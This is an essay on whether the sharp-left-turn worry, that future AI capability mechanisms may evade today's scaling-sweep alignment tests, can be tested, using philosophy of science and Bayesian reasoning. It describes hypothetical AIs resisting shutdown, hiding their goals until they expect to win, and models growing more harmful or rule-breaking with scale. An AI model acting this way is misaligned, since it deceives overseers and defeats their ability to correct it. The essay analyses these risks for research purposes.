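# Can the claim that scaling experiments miss future AI mechanisms ever be tested?

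## What is the objection, and which evidence does it set aside?

The unsampled-mechanism objection is that the dangerous gain in AI ability may come from a source that was absent from all scaling experiments. In these common experiments, researchers train or test AI models of increasing size and check at each size whether the models still do what their developers intend. Many people take a good result as a sign that larger models will behave well too, but if the objection is right, the result has little bearing on the danger.

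The danger usually discussed is the sharp left turn, a jump in which an AI's abilities carry over to domains far outside its training but its good behavior does not. Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the name in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Proponents think such a jump is likely. Critics doubt either the jump or the reasoning behind it, and some complain that the objection makes the worry impossible to disprove.

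### Properties, sweeps and mechanisms

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it does what its developers intend. Nobody can measure that as a whole, so researchers measure alignment properties, such as whether a model answers honestly, stays within the task a user gave it, and accepts shutdown. Each property needs a test that produces a number, for example the share of cases in which the model lies.

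A scaling sweep tracks one of these numbers across models of increasing size, usually measured in parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Researchers keep everything else as constant as they can, including the mix of training data, the training method, the tools the model may use and the test itself.

In a hypothetical scaling experiment, a laboratory trains five models with the same recipe, gives each one 1,000 tasks, interrupts every task with an instruction to stop, and counts how often the model continues.

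| Model size (billions of parameters) | Failures to stop, out of 1,000 (invented) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 4 | 19 |
| 16 | 22 |
| 64 | 20 |
| 256 | 20 |

The failure rate stays near 2%, and the differences between the rows are smaller than chance alone would produce. It is reasonable to expect that a sixth model, four times larger and built the same way, would also fail about 2% of the time. The dispute is over whether the flat line is evidence about a system that became powerful in some other way.

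In this debate, a mechanism is a source of capability gains, such as adding parameters and training data. Another is reinforcement learning on long reasoning, in which the model writes out many steps towards an answer and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. The invented sweep might include some of this training, but in a fixed amount, so it would not show the effect of increasing it. Learning after deployment, in which a system keeps acquiring lasting knowledge from its own work, would also be a mechanism, and none of the five models had it.

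Steven Byrnes (2025) described this last possibility in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. A group of mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. They generate ideas, discard the ones that do not hold together, and build on the rest, without any obvious limit. Byrnes judged in January 2025 that public models could generate ideas and often judge them, but had no good way to accumulate the results, since whatever a model worked out was lost at the end of a session unless its developers trained it again. He uses "sharp left turn" to mean the transition to systems that can generate ideas, judge them and accumulate the results. That transition might take a couple of years, so a mechanism missing from every past experiment could still arrive slowly.

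Real sweeps are messier than the invented one, and several recent ones found differences between model sizes. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on their own output, using the word "Excellent" as a fixed cue. The change in compliance with harmful requests increased steadily with model size. The smallest model became slightly safer, while the largest model's compliance rose by 64% and 65% on two standard tests. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared smaller and larger models from two families, running as agents under pressure to hit a performance target. The larger model broke more rules in one family and fewer in the other.

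The range of model sizes tested also matters. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers gave 13 models the same extra training on insecure code and measured how far bad behavior spread to unrelated topics. Larger models misbehaved more, and size accounted for 45% of the variation, but models above 200 billion parameters produced most of that pattern. The smallest models barely changed, which fits an earlier study that found no significant trend between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The 13 models came from several developers, so they differed in more than size. Still, someone who tested only models up to 32 billion parameters could have seen no trend and wrongly predicted none at larger sizes, with no new mechanism involved.

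### Soares's argument

Soares argues that training on tasks that look different rewards the same general skills, such as forming accurate beliefs and working out which actions lead to which results. On this view, a simple logical structure underlies these skills, much as arithmetic underlies every fact about counting apples. Soares compares this to a well with sloping sides, because a system that keeps improving tends to move towards the same general competence wherever its training begins.

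On this view, nothing similar draws a system toward particular goals, because general competence and an accurate picture of the world are useful for any aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares whom Byrnes quotes at length, attributes the difference to feedback. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but if a goal matches the developers' wishes in every case they tried and departs from them elsewhere, there is no failure for training to correct.

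Soares expects that a system will at some point generalize well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most skilled feats, and that its alignment will then prove shallow. The argument relies heavily on a comparison with humans, who reached the Moon without having evolved for it. Soares illustrates the problem with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains its AI in video games and simulations to follow objectives written in English, let certain characters remove it from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral dilemmas correctly. Everything goes well, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Once the system can generalize to new fields, its training still keeps its beliefs accurate but no longer makes it accept shutdown, because a system able to reason about its aims can work out that it will not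 achieve them once somebody switches it off.

Soares predicts that systems before the turn will get better on alignment tests, and that people will draw "a false sense of security" from the scores. Good results from a sweep are therefore what one would expect if his worry is correct.

The argument so far doesn't require a new mechanism, since a system might become generally competent simply because its developers kept enlarging it. Soares went further in a follow-up post the same year, responding to other researchers' plans through imagined dialogues. One imagined opponent points out that today's models learn by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the parameters a little at a time in whatever direction would have reduced the model's errors. If developers score behavior well, the opponent argues, each adjustment that makes the model more capable also moves its goals slightly in the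 right direction, so capabilities and goals should improve together. Soares answers that many of the gains in capability will probably come from elsewhere, in the same way that much of what modern humans can do is stored in culture and textbooks rather than in their genes. Those gains would not correct the model's goals, and developers might be unable to undo the damage with further training, since training did not produce the new abilities.

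The unsampled-mechanism objection depends on this step, which is the least developed part of the case. Soares states it as an expectation and supports it with the comparison to human culture, but does not say which mechanism would be responsible. The step is easy to confuse with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself. Soares allows that as one route to a sharp left turn but does not think the turn requires it.

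### Which claims a sweep can reach

A sweep over model size can provide evidence about one part of the argument without addressing the others. In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2022) divided the argument into three main claims, with two optional additions to the first that make the threat worse. The table shows what such a sweep could find out about each claim.

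| Claim | What a sweep over size can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Abilities generalize to many domains without specific training | Whether untrained skills improve as models grow | Whether another mechanism would carry them much further |
| 1a (optional). They do so in all domains at once | Whether skills rise together with size | Whether they would rise together under another mechanism |
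| 1b (optional). They do so in a sudden jump | Whether growth alone produces jumps | Jumps that come from, say, lasting memory |
| 2. Alignment methods that used to work now fail | Whether the methods hold up in larger models of the same kind | Whether they hold up when ability comes from something new |
| 3. Humans cannot prevent this or repair it | Nothing | Whether people would notice, and whether they could fix the problem in time |

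A sweep like the invented one, which records only an alignment property, is evidence only about claim 2. Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways that claim could come true. The new system may get its ability from something new, or it may reach a qualitatively higher level through more of the same. If more of the same is enough, a longer sweep would eventually run into the problem, although the largest models might be too dangerous to test. If the ability comes from something new, testing more model sizes does not help.

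Krakovna and colleagues also went further than Soares in suggesting what the new mechanism might be. In most of their examples, the AI does some of its learning or reasoning outside the training process, such as by writing documents for its own later use, searching for the prompts that make it perform best, or adding to a memory until the accumulated knowledge passes a critical point. A laboratory could build small versions of several of these, so mechanisms that experiments have not sampled may still be possible to sample.

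Another problem is that the number a sweep records doesn't directly measure a model's goals, which are what Soares is worried about. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *The Hot Mess of AI* when they studied whether models' mistakes become more systematic or more scattered as the models improve. Larger models made less scattered errors on easy tasks, but on hard tasks size either made no difference or increased the scatter. The method needs a target with a definite right answer, which they note limits what it can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. A flat rate of failures to stop has a similar limit, since a model might stop because it accepts correction or because it has lost nothing by stopping so far.

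### The objection, and how strongly people mean it

Put as an argument, the objection runs:

1. A scaling sweep shows how an alignment property behaves when models gain ability through the mechanisms that the sweep contained.
2. The dangerous gain in ability will come through a mechanism that the sweep did not contain.
3. Results under one mechanism are evidence about another only if there is reason to think that both affect the property in the same way.
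4. There is no good reason to think so here.
5. The sweep is therefore little or no evidence about whether the property will survive the dangerous gain.

Step 2 is a forecast about technology, and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, disputes it in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He argues that if the dangerous systems are scaled-up versions of current ones, then finding out which alignment methods scale is valuable information. He grants that they might not be, but thinks people should then expect superintelligence later and regard the present line of development as less risky. The point about risk seems fair, but the point about timing follows only if the missing mechanism takes long to find.

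The word "little" in the conclusion comes from step 4, and people who make the objection mean quite different things by "little". The likelihood ratio helps to distinguish these meanings. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the observation should not change anyone's mind. Suppose someone gives the sharp left turn a 30% chance before seeing the flat line in the invented sweep. Taken at face value, the flat line might seem a tenth as probable if a turn is coming as if it is not, which would lower the 30% to about 4%.

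In its weak form, the objection is that the flat line is weaker evidence than it looks. The correct ratio might be a half, which would take the 30% to about 18%. This is hard to dispute, because extrapolation becomes less reliable with distance even when nothing new appears. Jeremy Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, gives a mathematical reason. Canale models the effort needed to keep a given risk at a fixed safe level as a power of capability *N*, *B* = *aN*^α. When α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than capability, and when α is above 1, it grows faster. Canale proves that if the true curve is a sum of several such powers, a fit on small models will underestimate the exponent that governs large ones. In an invented example where the effort is *N*^0.5 + 0.001*N*^1.5, the exponent is about 0.51 around *N* = 10 and about 1.49 around *N* = 100,000, because the second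 term is present from the start but at first too small to notice. An unsampled mechanism is a harder case, because its term is absent from the small models' data and more precise measurement would not reveal it.

In the middle form of the objection, the flat line is almost no evidence. Soares similarly called it "not much evidence either way" that language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. The reasoning is that good scores before the turn are about as probable whether or not a turn is coming. With a likelihood ratio of 0.95, the 30% probability falls only to 29%. Anyone who takes this view should also accept that the rise reported in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* is hardly evidence for the worry. They could sensibly answer that alignment too weak to survive growth alone is unlikely to survive anything harsher,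 but this answer assumes that evidence about one mechanism applies to another, which contradicts step 4.

In the strong form of the objection, no observation made before the turn could be evidence about what happens after it. The ratio is then exactly 1 for every experiment that anyone could run in time, and the 30% never changes. Barak comes close to attributing this view to Yudkowsky and Soares when he describes their outlook as "anti empirical". Their own text is more guarded. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares testing a weak AI to making a co-worker mock dictator of a town to find out how the co-worker would rule a country. The mock dictator knows that the townspeople can still intervene. They write that any lesson carried from the weak AI to the powerful one "routes through an untested theory of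 how minds change". Such a lesson can still be weak evidence, and a commenter under Barak's post called the stronger reading a strawman. Soares has also named a few things that would count against the sharp left turn, including a better technical understanding of intelligence.

The mock-dictator comparison also raises a difficulty that has little to do with mechanisms. The co-worker's opportunity changes, but their mind may not. A sweep that included every mechanism in the final system would still not give the AI a real chance to seize power. Barak replies that ability and responsibility will both grow gradually, so misbehavior should come to light while the stakes are still small. That reply is more persuasive about mechanisms, which researchers can add to an experiment one at a time, than about an opportunity that an AI may have good reason to wait for.

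Whether the worry can be tested depends on its form. Adding the missing mechanism to the recipe and running the sweep again would test the weak form. Testing the middle form requires an experiment that contains the feared mechanism or a close relative of it, which may be impossible to build safely or early enough, and running more sizes doesn't help. Under the strong form, no experiment run beforehand counts as a test. The strong form still predicts a sharp left turn, so a superintelligence that arrived without one would refute it, but too late for the answer to be useful.

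## What would make such a claim testable?

Critics of the sharp left turn often call it unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show it to be false. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), for example, titled their essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Philosophers of science have debated falsifiability for most of a century and have found several reasons a claim can be hard to test, some of which are not flaws in the claim.

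### Popper's criterion

In 1919 Karl Popper was a student in Vienna and helped with the social work of Alfred Adler, a psychologist who traced much of human behavior to feelings of inferiority. Popper (1957) recalled in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* describing to Adler a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory. Adler explained it immediately, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that Adler could explain any behavior this way. In Adler's terms, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child both feel inferior, and the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime while the second needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper decided that this constant fit, which Adler's admirers thought was the theory's great strength, was a weakness.

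He contrasted it with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun should appear slightly out of place. This shift is visible only during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed an eclipse in 1919 and found the shift, but it could easily have found none, and then Einstein would have been wrong.

Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it. Some theories are more testable than others because they rule out more. A confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky, meaning that people unaware of the theory would have expected something else.

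The sharp left turn passes this test in one respect, because it would be refuted if superintelligence arrived without such a turn. Its proponents take no such risk with scaling sweeps. Soares expects alignment scores to improve before the turn, so a good sweep fits his view, but a bad one would too. Critics also expect good results, so predicting them isn't risky. Unlike Adler, Soares listed in advance the results that would not change his mind, so that he could point back to the list later. This is more open than explaining each result as it comes in, but it is still not a prediction.

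### Auxiliary assumptions

Popper's criterion is simplest to apply if a theory implies, on its own, what people will observe. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, argued that no hypothesis in physics does this. To predict anything, a physicist must combine the hypothesis with many auxiliary assumptions, including assumptions about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

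Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* gives the example of Newton's theory that light consists of tiny particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly, and many people concluded that light could not consist of particles. Duhem pointed out that the prediction also depended on what Newton had assumed about the forces between the particles and the water. Physicists who wanted to keep the particles could have changed the forces instead. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess which organ is ailing from the symptoms of the whole body, unlike a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart.

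W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that people can go on believing any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs. In an extreme case, they can claim to have hallucinated. Philosophers now call the combined idea the Duhem-Quine thesis.

The sharp left turn also needs auxiliary assumptions before it implies anything about a sweep. Someone who predicts that the invented sweep, in which five models failed to stop about 2% of the time, would have shown a rising failure rate if a turn were coming has to assume at least that:

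- the mechanism in the sweep affects alignment in the same way as the one that will produce the dangerous gain;
- failures to stop reflect what the models are aiming at;
- the models behave in the test as they would outside it;
- the largest model is near enough to the turn for early signs to appear.

A flat line shows that the worry or one of these assumptions is wrong. Anyone who makes the unsampled-mechanism objection gives up the assumption about the mechanism. Critics need that assumption too, because without it they cannot conclude from a flat line that a more powerful system would be safe. The two sides therefore disagree about a substantive claim they had both relied on, and calling the objection an excuse doesn't settle whether that claim is true.

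### Good and bad rescues

Still, if proponents can always blame an assumption, we need a way to tell a reasonable rescue from an evasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two attempts to rescue Newton's theory. When Uranus did not move as the theory implied, astronomers kept the theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led them to Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and nobody explained the orbit satisfactorily until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

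Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, based a test on such cases. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he described a research programme as a hard core of central claims surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. Scientists defend the core and adjust the belt, and Lakatos thought they were right to, because every theory faces facts that it cannot explain. He called a programme progressive if it leads to surprising new predictions that come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return decades later, and it did, after both men had died. Lakatos called a programme degenerating if its defenders only ever adjust it to fit what has already happened. His example was Marxism, whose followers had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialized society and, when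 it came in Russia, explained it afterwards.

In these terms, the hard core of Soares's view is that abilities generalize further than alignment does, and the protective belt includes his expectation that many gains will come from outside training. He published that expectation in 2022, several years before the sweeps in the previous section, so he did not invent it to explain away their results. But predicting an unspecified mechanism is like predicting an eighth planet without saying where to look. Proponents could make a more precise prediction, as was done for Neptune, by saying, for example, that adding a lasting memory to the models in the invented sweep would raise the rate of failures to stop from 2% to 10% as the memory filled up. Critics would expect the rate to stay near 2%. If it rose, the programme would have made progress. If it didn't, and proponents moved on to a second mechanism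 and then a third, the programme would be degenerating. The list of candidate mechanisms from Krakovna and colleagues is a start, but it isn't yet a prediction.

Lakatos also thought that a young programme might need decades before it predicted anything, and that it was not dishonest to stay with a degenerating one as long as its defenders kept the record of its failures public. His test is therefore more useful for judging a long history than for deciding what to believe about a worry this recent.

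### Norton's case against the criterion

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks falsifiability is the wrong thing to ask about. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* (2025), he points out that bad theories are often easy to test. Nineteenth-century believers in a flat earth drew it as a disc with the North Pole in the middle, which implied an enormous distance between the southern tips of Africa and South America that any sailor could check. People who claim to find underground water with a stick also make testable predictions, and in 1986 a German ministry paid for a test of 500 such people. Good theories can also be unfalsifiable. For most of the history of atomic theory, its defenders said atoms were far too small for anyone to detect, which left no way to prove them wrong.

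Negating a falsifiable claim can also produce an unfalsifiable one, a problem that Norton credits to the logician Carl Hempel. "All electrons have spin one half" is falsifiable because one exception would refute it, but "some electron does not have spin one half" is not, because nobody can check every electron. Likewise, "alignment survives every mechanism" is falsifiable, but "some mechanism exists under which alignment fails" is not, since there is always another mechanism to try. This gives critics no real advantage, because the difference comes from the words "some" and "every", not from how AI works. Proponents also go beyond the "some" version by claiming that such a mechanism will produce the dangerous gain.

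Norton would replace the falsifiability criterion with the strength of the evidence, which also comes in degrees. He advises critics of string theory, a theory of fundamental physics that may never be testable at reachable energies, to stop arguing about falsifiability and ask what evidence supports the theory. The same advice would suit critics of the sharp left turn, because we can't judge how probable that worry is from how easy it is to test.

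Norton still finds one use for falsifiability. If a claim seems unfalsifiable, the underlying problem may be that no evidence can bear on it or that its defenders keep explaining failures away. These problems call for different responses, so it helps to identify exactly why a test is missing.

### Three reasons a test might be missing

A claim is untestable in principle if no possible observation could count for or against it. One of Norton's examples is a parallel universe that never affects ours. A claim is untestable in practice if such an observation is possible but nobody can make it safely or in time. The remaining possibility is that the claim will be tested, but only after the point of no return, when humans can no longer correct a misaligned AI.

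| Form of the objection | Status of the worry |
|---|---|
| Weak: the sweep is weaker evidence than it looks | Testable now |
| Middle: the sweep is almost no evidence | Untestable in practice until somebody can safely build an experiment with the feared mechanism |
| Strong: no earlier result is evidence | Testable only after the point of no return |

All of these forms of the claim are testable in principle. The strong form would become untestable if a superintelligence arrived and stayed aligned, and proponents replied that the real turn was still ahead. Soares has ruled out that reply for himself by writing that such an outcome would "obviously convince" him.

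An untestable claim can also become testable. Claims about atoms were untestable in practice until the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when chemists and physicists found ways to get evidence about them. Theory can sometimes settle a claim that direct tests can't. Norton asks whether there might be an undiscovered chemical element between nitrogen and oxygen. No search could rule it out, because a searcher would have to look everywhere and forever, but physicists ruled it out by working out which elements are possible. A good enough theory of intelligence might similarly show which unsampled mechanisms are possible, but nobody has one yet.

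### A worked example

The likelihood ratio shows how much a sweep should change a person's belief. Suppose someone gives the sharp left turn a probability of 0.30, and the failure rate has a 0.90 probability of staying flat across a sweep if the worry is true and 0.95 if it is false.

In 1,000 situations like this one, the worry would be true in 300, and 270 of those would produce a good sweep. It would be false in the other 700, and 665 of those would produce a good sweep. The worry would therefore be true in 270 of the 935 cases with a good sweep (0.29) and in 30 of the 65 cases with a bad one (0.46).

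Odds are easier to use for several sweeps. They are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.30 gives odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Each new result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, for a good sweep and 0.10/0.05, or 2, for a bad one. Ten good sweeps lower the odds to about 0.25 and the probability to 0.20.

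| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the worry |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.30 |
| One good sweep | 0.947 | 0.29 |
| Ten good sweeps, independent | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Ten good sweeps, closely related | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| One bad sweep | 2 | 0.46 |
| Any number of sweeps with a ratio of exactly 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

The multiplication is valid only if the sweeps are independent, meaning that once we know whether the worry is true, the result of one sweep doesn't help predict the next. Sweeps that share a mechanism are not independent. If scaling up the present kind of training preserves a model's willingness to stop, ten laboratories that scale it up will all find that it does, and if it doesn't, most of them will find that too. The row for closely related sweeps assumes that after one good result, each further one has a probability of 0.99 if the worry is true and 0.995 if it is false.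 The nine extra sweeps then lower the probability that the worry is true by only about one percentage point. Ten sweeps that each contained a different mechanism would be closer to independent, and would provide much stronger evidence than ten repetitions.

Under the strong form of the objection, the ratio for a good sweep is exactly 1, so the probability stays at 0.30. But a bad sweep is then also equally probable whether or not the worry is correct, so its ratio is 1 too. Anyone who takes the strong form therefore cannot count bad results as support for the worry.

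### If a bad result would raise belief, a good one must lower it

The 1,000 situations also show why this is a general rule. The sweep sorts them into 935 with a good result and 65 with a bad one, but it doesn't change in how many the worry is true. The worry is true in 300 before anyone looks, and in 270 plus 30 afterwards. If it is true in more than 30% of the bad group, it has to be true in less than 30% of the good group, or the total would be more than 300. As a formula, with *H* for the worry and *E* for a good sweep:

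P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*)

The starting probability is a weighted average of the two possible later ones, so they cannot both be above it. In the example, 0.30 ≈ 0.289 × 0.935 + 0.462 × 0.065.

Eliezer Yudkowsky derives this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and illustrates it with witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, described in 1631 how an accused woman's fear in prison was taken as proof of guilt, and so was her calm, since witches were said to pretend to be innocent. A proponent would make the same mistake by counting failed sweeps as support for the sharp left turn and also counting successful ones as support because Soares predicted a false sense of security. Soares avoids this mistake because he counts good scores as almost no evidence either way.

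The two changes don't have to be the same size, though. In the example, a bad sweep raises the probability by 0.16 and a good one lowers it by only 0.01, because bad sweeps are much rarer. It would take thirteen independent good sweeps to cancel one bad one. So proponents can consistently treat a good sweep as weak evidence and a bad one as strong evidence. But they then have to accept that sweeps under the present mechanism bear on the danger, and that a long enough series of good and varied ones ought to change their minds.

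### One theory or a pair?

It is unclear whether a single claim can be unfalsifiable, because a likelihood ratio always compares two claims. People on an online forum argued about this after a critic complained that researchers at Soares's institute rarely make predictions about the years before a catastrophe.

One participant argued that "unfalsifiable" properly describes a pair of theories. Two theories are testable against each other if people expect to come across evidence that would shift their confidence from one to the other. If there is no such evidence, the theories make the same predictions, and the reassuring one is as untestable as the other.

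An opponent preferred the ordinary definition, under which a theory is falsifiable if some observation could contradict it, and argued that a theory can be falsifiable when its rival is not. For example, "Jesus will not come again" could turn out to be false tomorrow, but no number of days without his return would refute "Jesus will come again." The opponent added that early claims about what an AI could do were also unfalsifiable, though they might turn out to be right. If the AI models of 2025 had lacked charisma, this would not have refuted the claim that an AI can be charismatic.

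The defender of pairs replied that each day without a second coming is slight evidence against it, and that over enough days this evidence adds up. The defender also objected that the ordinary definition is too strict, because standard theories of cosmology give at least a tiny probability to almost any observation, so no observation strictly contradicts them. The opponent answered that cosmologists take certain background assumptions for granted, which is Duhem's point again.

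When deciding what to believe, it is better to test the pair of competing hypotheses than either one alone. *Inductive Logic*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, as in the worked example. The philosopher Elliott Sober has proposed a standard of testability based on such comparisons. But Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, argues that Sober's version limits auxiliary assumptions so weakly that almost any theory passes, so it would not help identify the bad ones. The ordinary definition remains useful for judging how much risk a theory's proponents have taken. Critics may fairly give Soares less credit for a view that rules out little in advance.

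If proponents and critics expect good sweeps with the same probability, critics can't count those sweeps as evidence for their own view. Their forecast that alignment will survive is then as untested as the proponents' claim.

### When does untestability count against a claim?

Vojtech Kovarik, who co-wrote *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), a paper about whether science could detect such risks, asked on the same forum for examples of claims now known to be true that would have been untestable in slightly different circumstances. One suggestion was to imagine people who have always lived in an underground bunker. They would notice that things fall down, but Newton's idea that all objects attract each other would seem stranger and make no difference to anything they saw. Somebody replied that the people in the bunker could measure the attraction between two heavy weights, and Kovarik accepted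 that this partly spoiled the example.

A better example is the theory that billions of other galaxies exist. In about 100 billion years, distant galaxies will have moved out of view, and astronomers living then will see a single lump of matter with nothing around it. The theory will still be true, but they will have no way to check it.

Kovarik then asked when it is a mistake to treat a claim's untestability as evidence against it. One reply was that it must be a mistake at least half the time, because if a claim is untestable then so is its negation, and untestability can't be evidence against both. This is right if "untestable" describes a claim and its negation together, but it fails under the ordinary definition, as Norton's electrons show. Kovarik thought the inference worked as a rule of thumb against conspiracy theories and wishful thinking, but that many scientists apply it too widely.

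A missing test is evidence against a claim to the extent that a test would probably exist if the claim were true. A commenter under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a post about the plans of Soares's institute, argued that one usually would, since someone who can predict the climate of 2100 ought to be able to say something about 2040 and 2070, even if they can't predict tomorrow's weather. By that standard, the shortage of predictions about the years before a new mechanism arrives should lower confidence in the claim, but only modestly, because a real danger that appears only with the new mechanism might give few early signs.

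In the replies to Kovarik's question, one participant suggested being suspicious when someone is highly confident in a claim that nobody can test in practice, and Kovarik agreed. In the worked example, even a bad sweep raises the probability of the worry only from 0.30 to 0.46. Proponents who put it at 0.90 must have got most of their confidence from another argument, such as the comparison with human evolution, and that argument has to be strong enough to support it.

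## When is it fair to say that past evidence will not carry over?

Anyone confident that a good record will end needs an argument about what will end it. Such arguments are sometimes excellent. A fund can pay its investors on time for years and still be a fraud, and Eliezer Yudkowsky uses such a fund in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) to defend the worry about advanced AI. But people also claim without support that next time will be different, so we need a way to tell the good arguments from the bad ones.

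### A fund that has always paid

The piece is a dialogue in which the Spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated announces that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman got back 144% of their money after two years, or 20% a year. The Spokesperson concludes that the next investors will do equally well and dismisses any doubt as mere theory. The Epistemologist, a specialist in what counts as knowledge, answers that people have observed the past payouts, but not the next one or the rule that leads to it from the past ones, so that rule has to come from a theory.

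Bankman's payouts fit two theories. He may be a brilliant investor, or he may be running a Ponzi scheme, which uses new investors' money to pay earlier ones until too little new money comes in. People can't directly see whether he is honest, so to choose between the theories they have to draw on other knowledge, such as how rarely anyone earns a steady 20% a year and how often people start covering up losses after their first plan fails.

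The Spokesperson then asks whether the fund will collapse within two years. The Epistemologist doesn't know, and the Spokesperson calls the suspicion unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky answers that a single tail would refute someone who thinks a coin always lands heads, while no toss would strictly refute someone who thinks it is fair. It would still be silly to assume that a coin found in the street always lands heads.

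In the coin example, though, a few tosses can make the bold theory much more likely. Suppose one street coin in 1,000 always lands heads. After ten heads in a row, the probability that this is such a coin is about a half, because a fair coin has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that run. The theory became more likely because it passed the kind of risky test that Popper valued. Whether the fund's payouts support its honesty in the same way depends on how likely a fraud would have been to collapse by now. The table shows the confidence of someone who starts out 95% sure that the fund is a fraud and assumes that an honest fund would always pay.

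| Chance that a fraud collapses in any two years | After one payout | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 37% |
| 5% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| None until a later stage | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The Epistemologist uses 50% as an illustrative chance that a fraud would collapse before each payout, and at that rate each payout halves the odds of fraud. A skeptic who expects a collapse at any moment therefore has to become less confident each time it fails to happen. A skeptic who expects it only at a later stage doesn't, but that position is convenient unless the skeptic can say how to recognize the stage.

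When the dialogue turns to AI, Yudkowsky describes a sequence of stages. The first AIs are too simple to consider harming humanity. Later ones talk openly about foolish plans to do it, until companies train them to stop talking that way. The next AIs have more coherent goals, later ones are clever enough to hide their goals, and the last ones act because they expect to win. Good behavior means something different at each stage, so good behavior early on is weak evidence about the last stage. This puts the AI worry in the bottom row of the table. Yudkowsky admits that the stages are vastly oversimplified. They are also hard to identify, because an AI that hides its goals well would look much like one with nothing to hide.

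### Choosing where a record applies

A Scientist in the dialogue suggests a compromise in which people extend observations only to conditions like those in which they made them. The Epistemologist accepts this but points out that it settles nothing, because "while Bankman is still attracting money" is also a condition, and every payout so far happened under it. At the other extreme, a troll could object that every measurement of the electron's mass took place before 2025 and is therefore no evidence about later years. People have to argue about which conditions matter, and that argument will involve theories about how the world works.

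Yudkowsky thinks simple extrapolation is sometimes right. Measurements of the electron's mass have agreed for a century, the electron has no known parts, and nobody knows of anything else that bears on the question. He also gives two conditions for forecasting from a class of past cases. There must be only one defensible choice of class, and the new case must resemble the old ones as closely as they resemble each other. This year's holiday shopping meets both conditions. A sixth model in the invented scaling sweep, built with the same recipe as the first five, more or less meets them too, but a system that gained its abilities in some new way does not.

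One objection in the dialogue's comments was that no real empiricist would look only at Bankman's payouts. They would also look at other people who had offered deals this good, find that most were swindlers, and reject the offer without any deep theory. Another commenter replied that choosing to compare Bankman with those people, rather than with his own past, already involves theory. Both seem right, because the evidence against Bankman is ordinary evidence, but it helps only someone who has chosen the right comparison.

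Others complained that the Spokesperson is a caricature. One later reviewer had found nobody in 2024 who argued that AI must be safe because it had not killed everyone yet. When somebody offered the essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu as an example, the reviewer replied that they, unlike the Spokesperson, don't dismiss all reasoning about the future. Readers who defended the dialogue said they had met the crude argument in public debate. The more relevant argument here comes from critics such as Barak, who have reasons for expecting results to carry over, including the forecast that powerful systems will be enlarged versions of current ones.

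Two other comments weakened the analogy more. One pointed out that current methods are not enough to build superintelligence and don't look very dangerous at larger scale, so the worry is about methods that people have yet to invent, whereas Ponzi schemes are old and familiar. The other noted that nobody understands future AI well enough to know anything comparable to the fact that steady 20% returns are extremely hard to earn. That fact is the main reason to doubt Bankman. Without a similar fact about AI, the dialogue shows that a good record could mislead us, but not that it probably does.

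### Safe because limited

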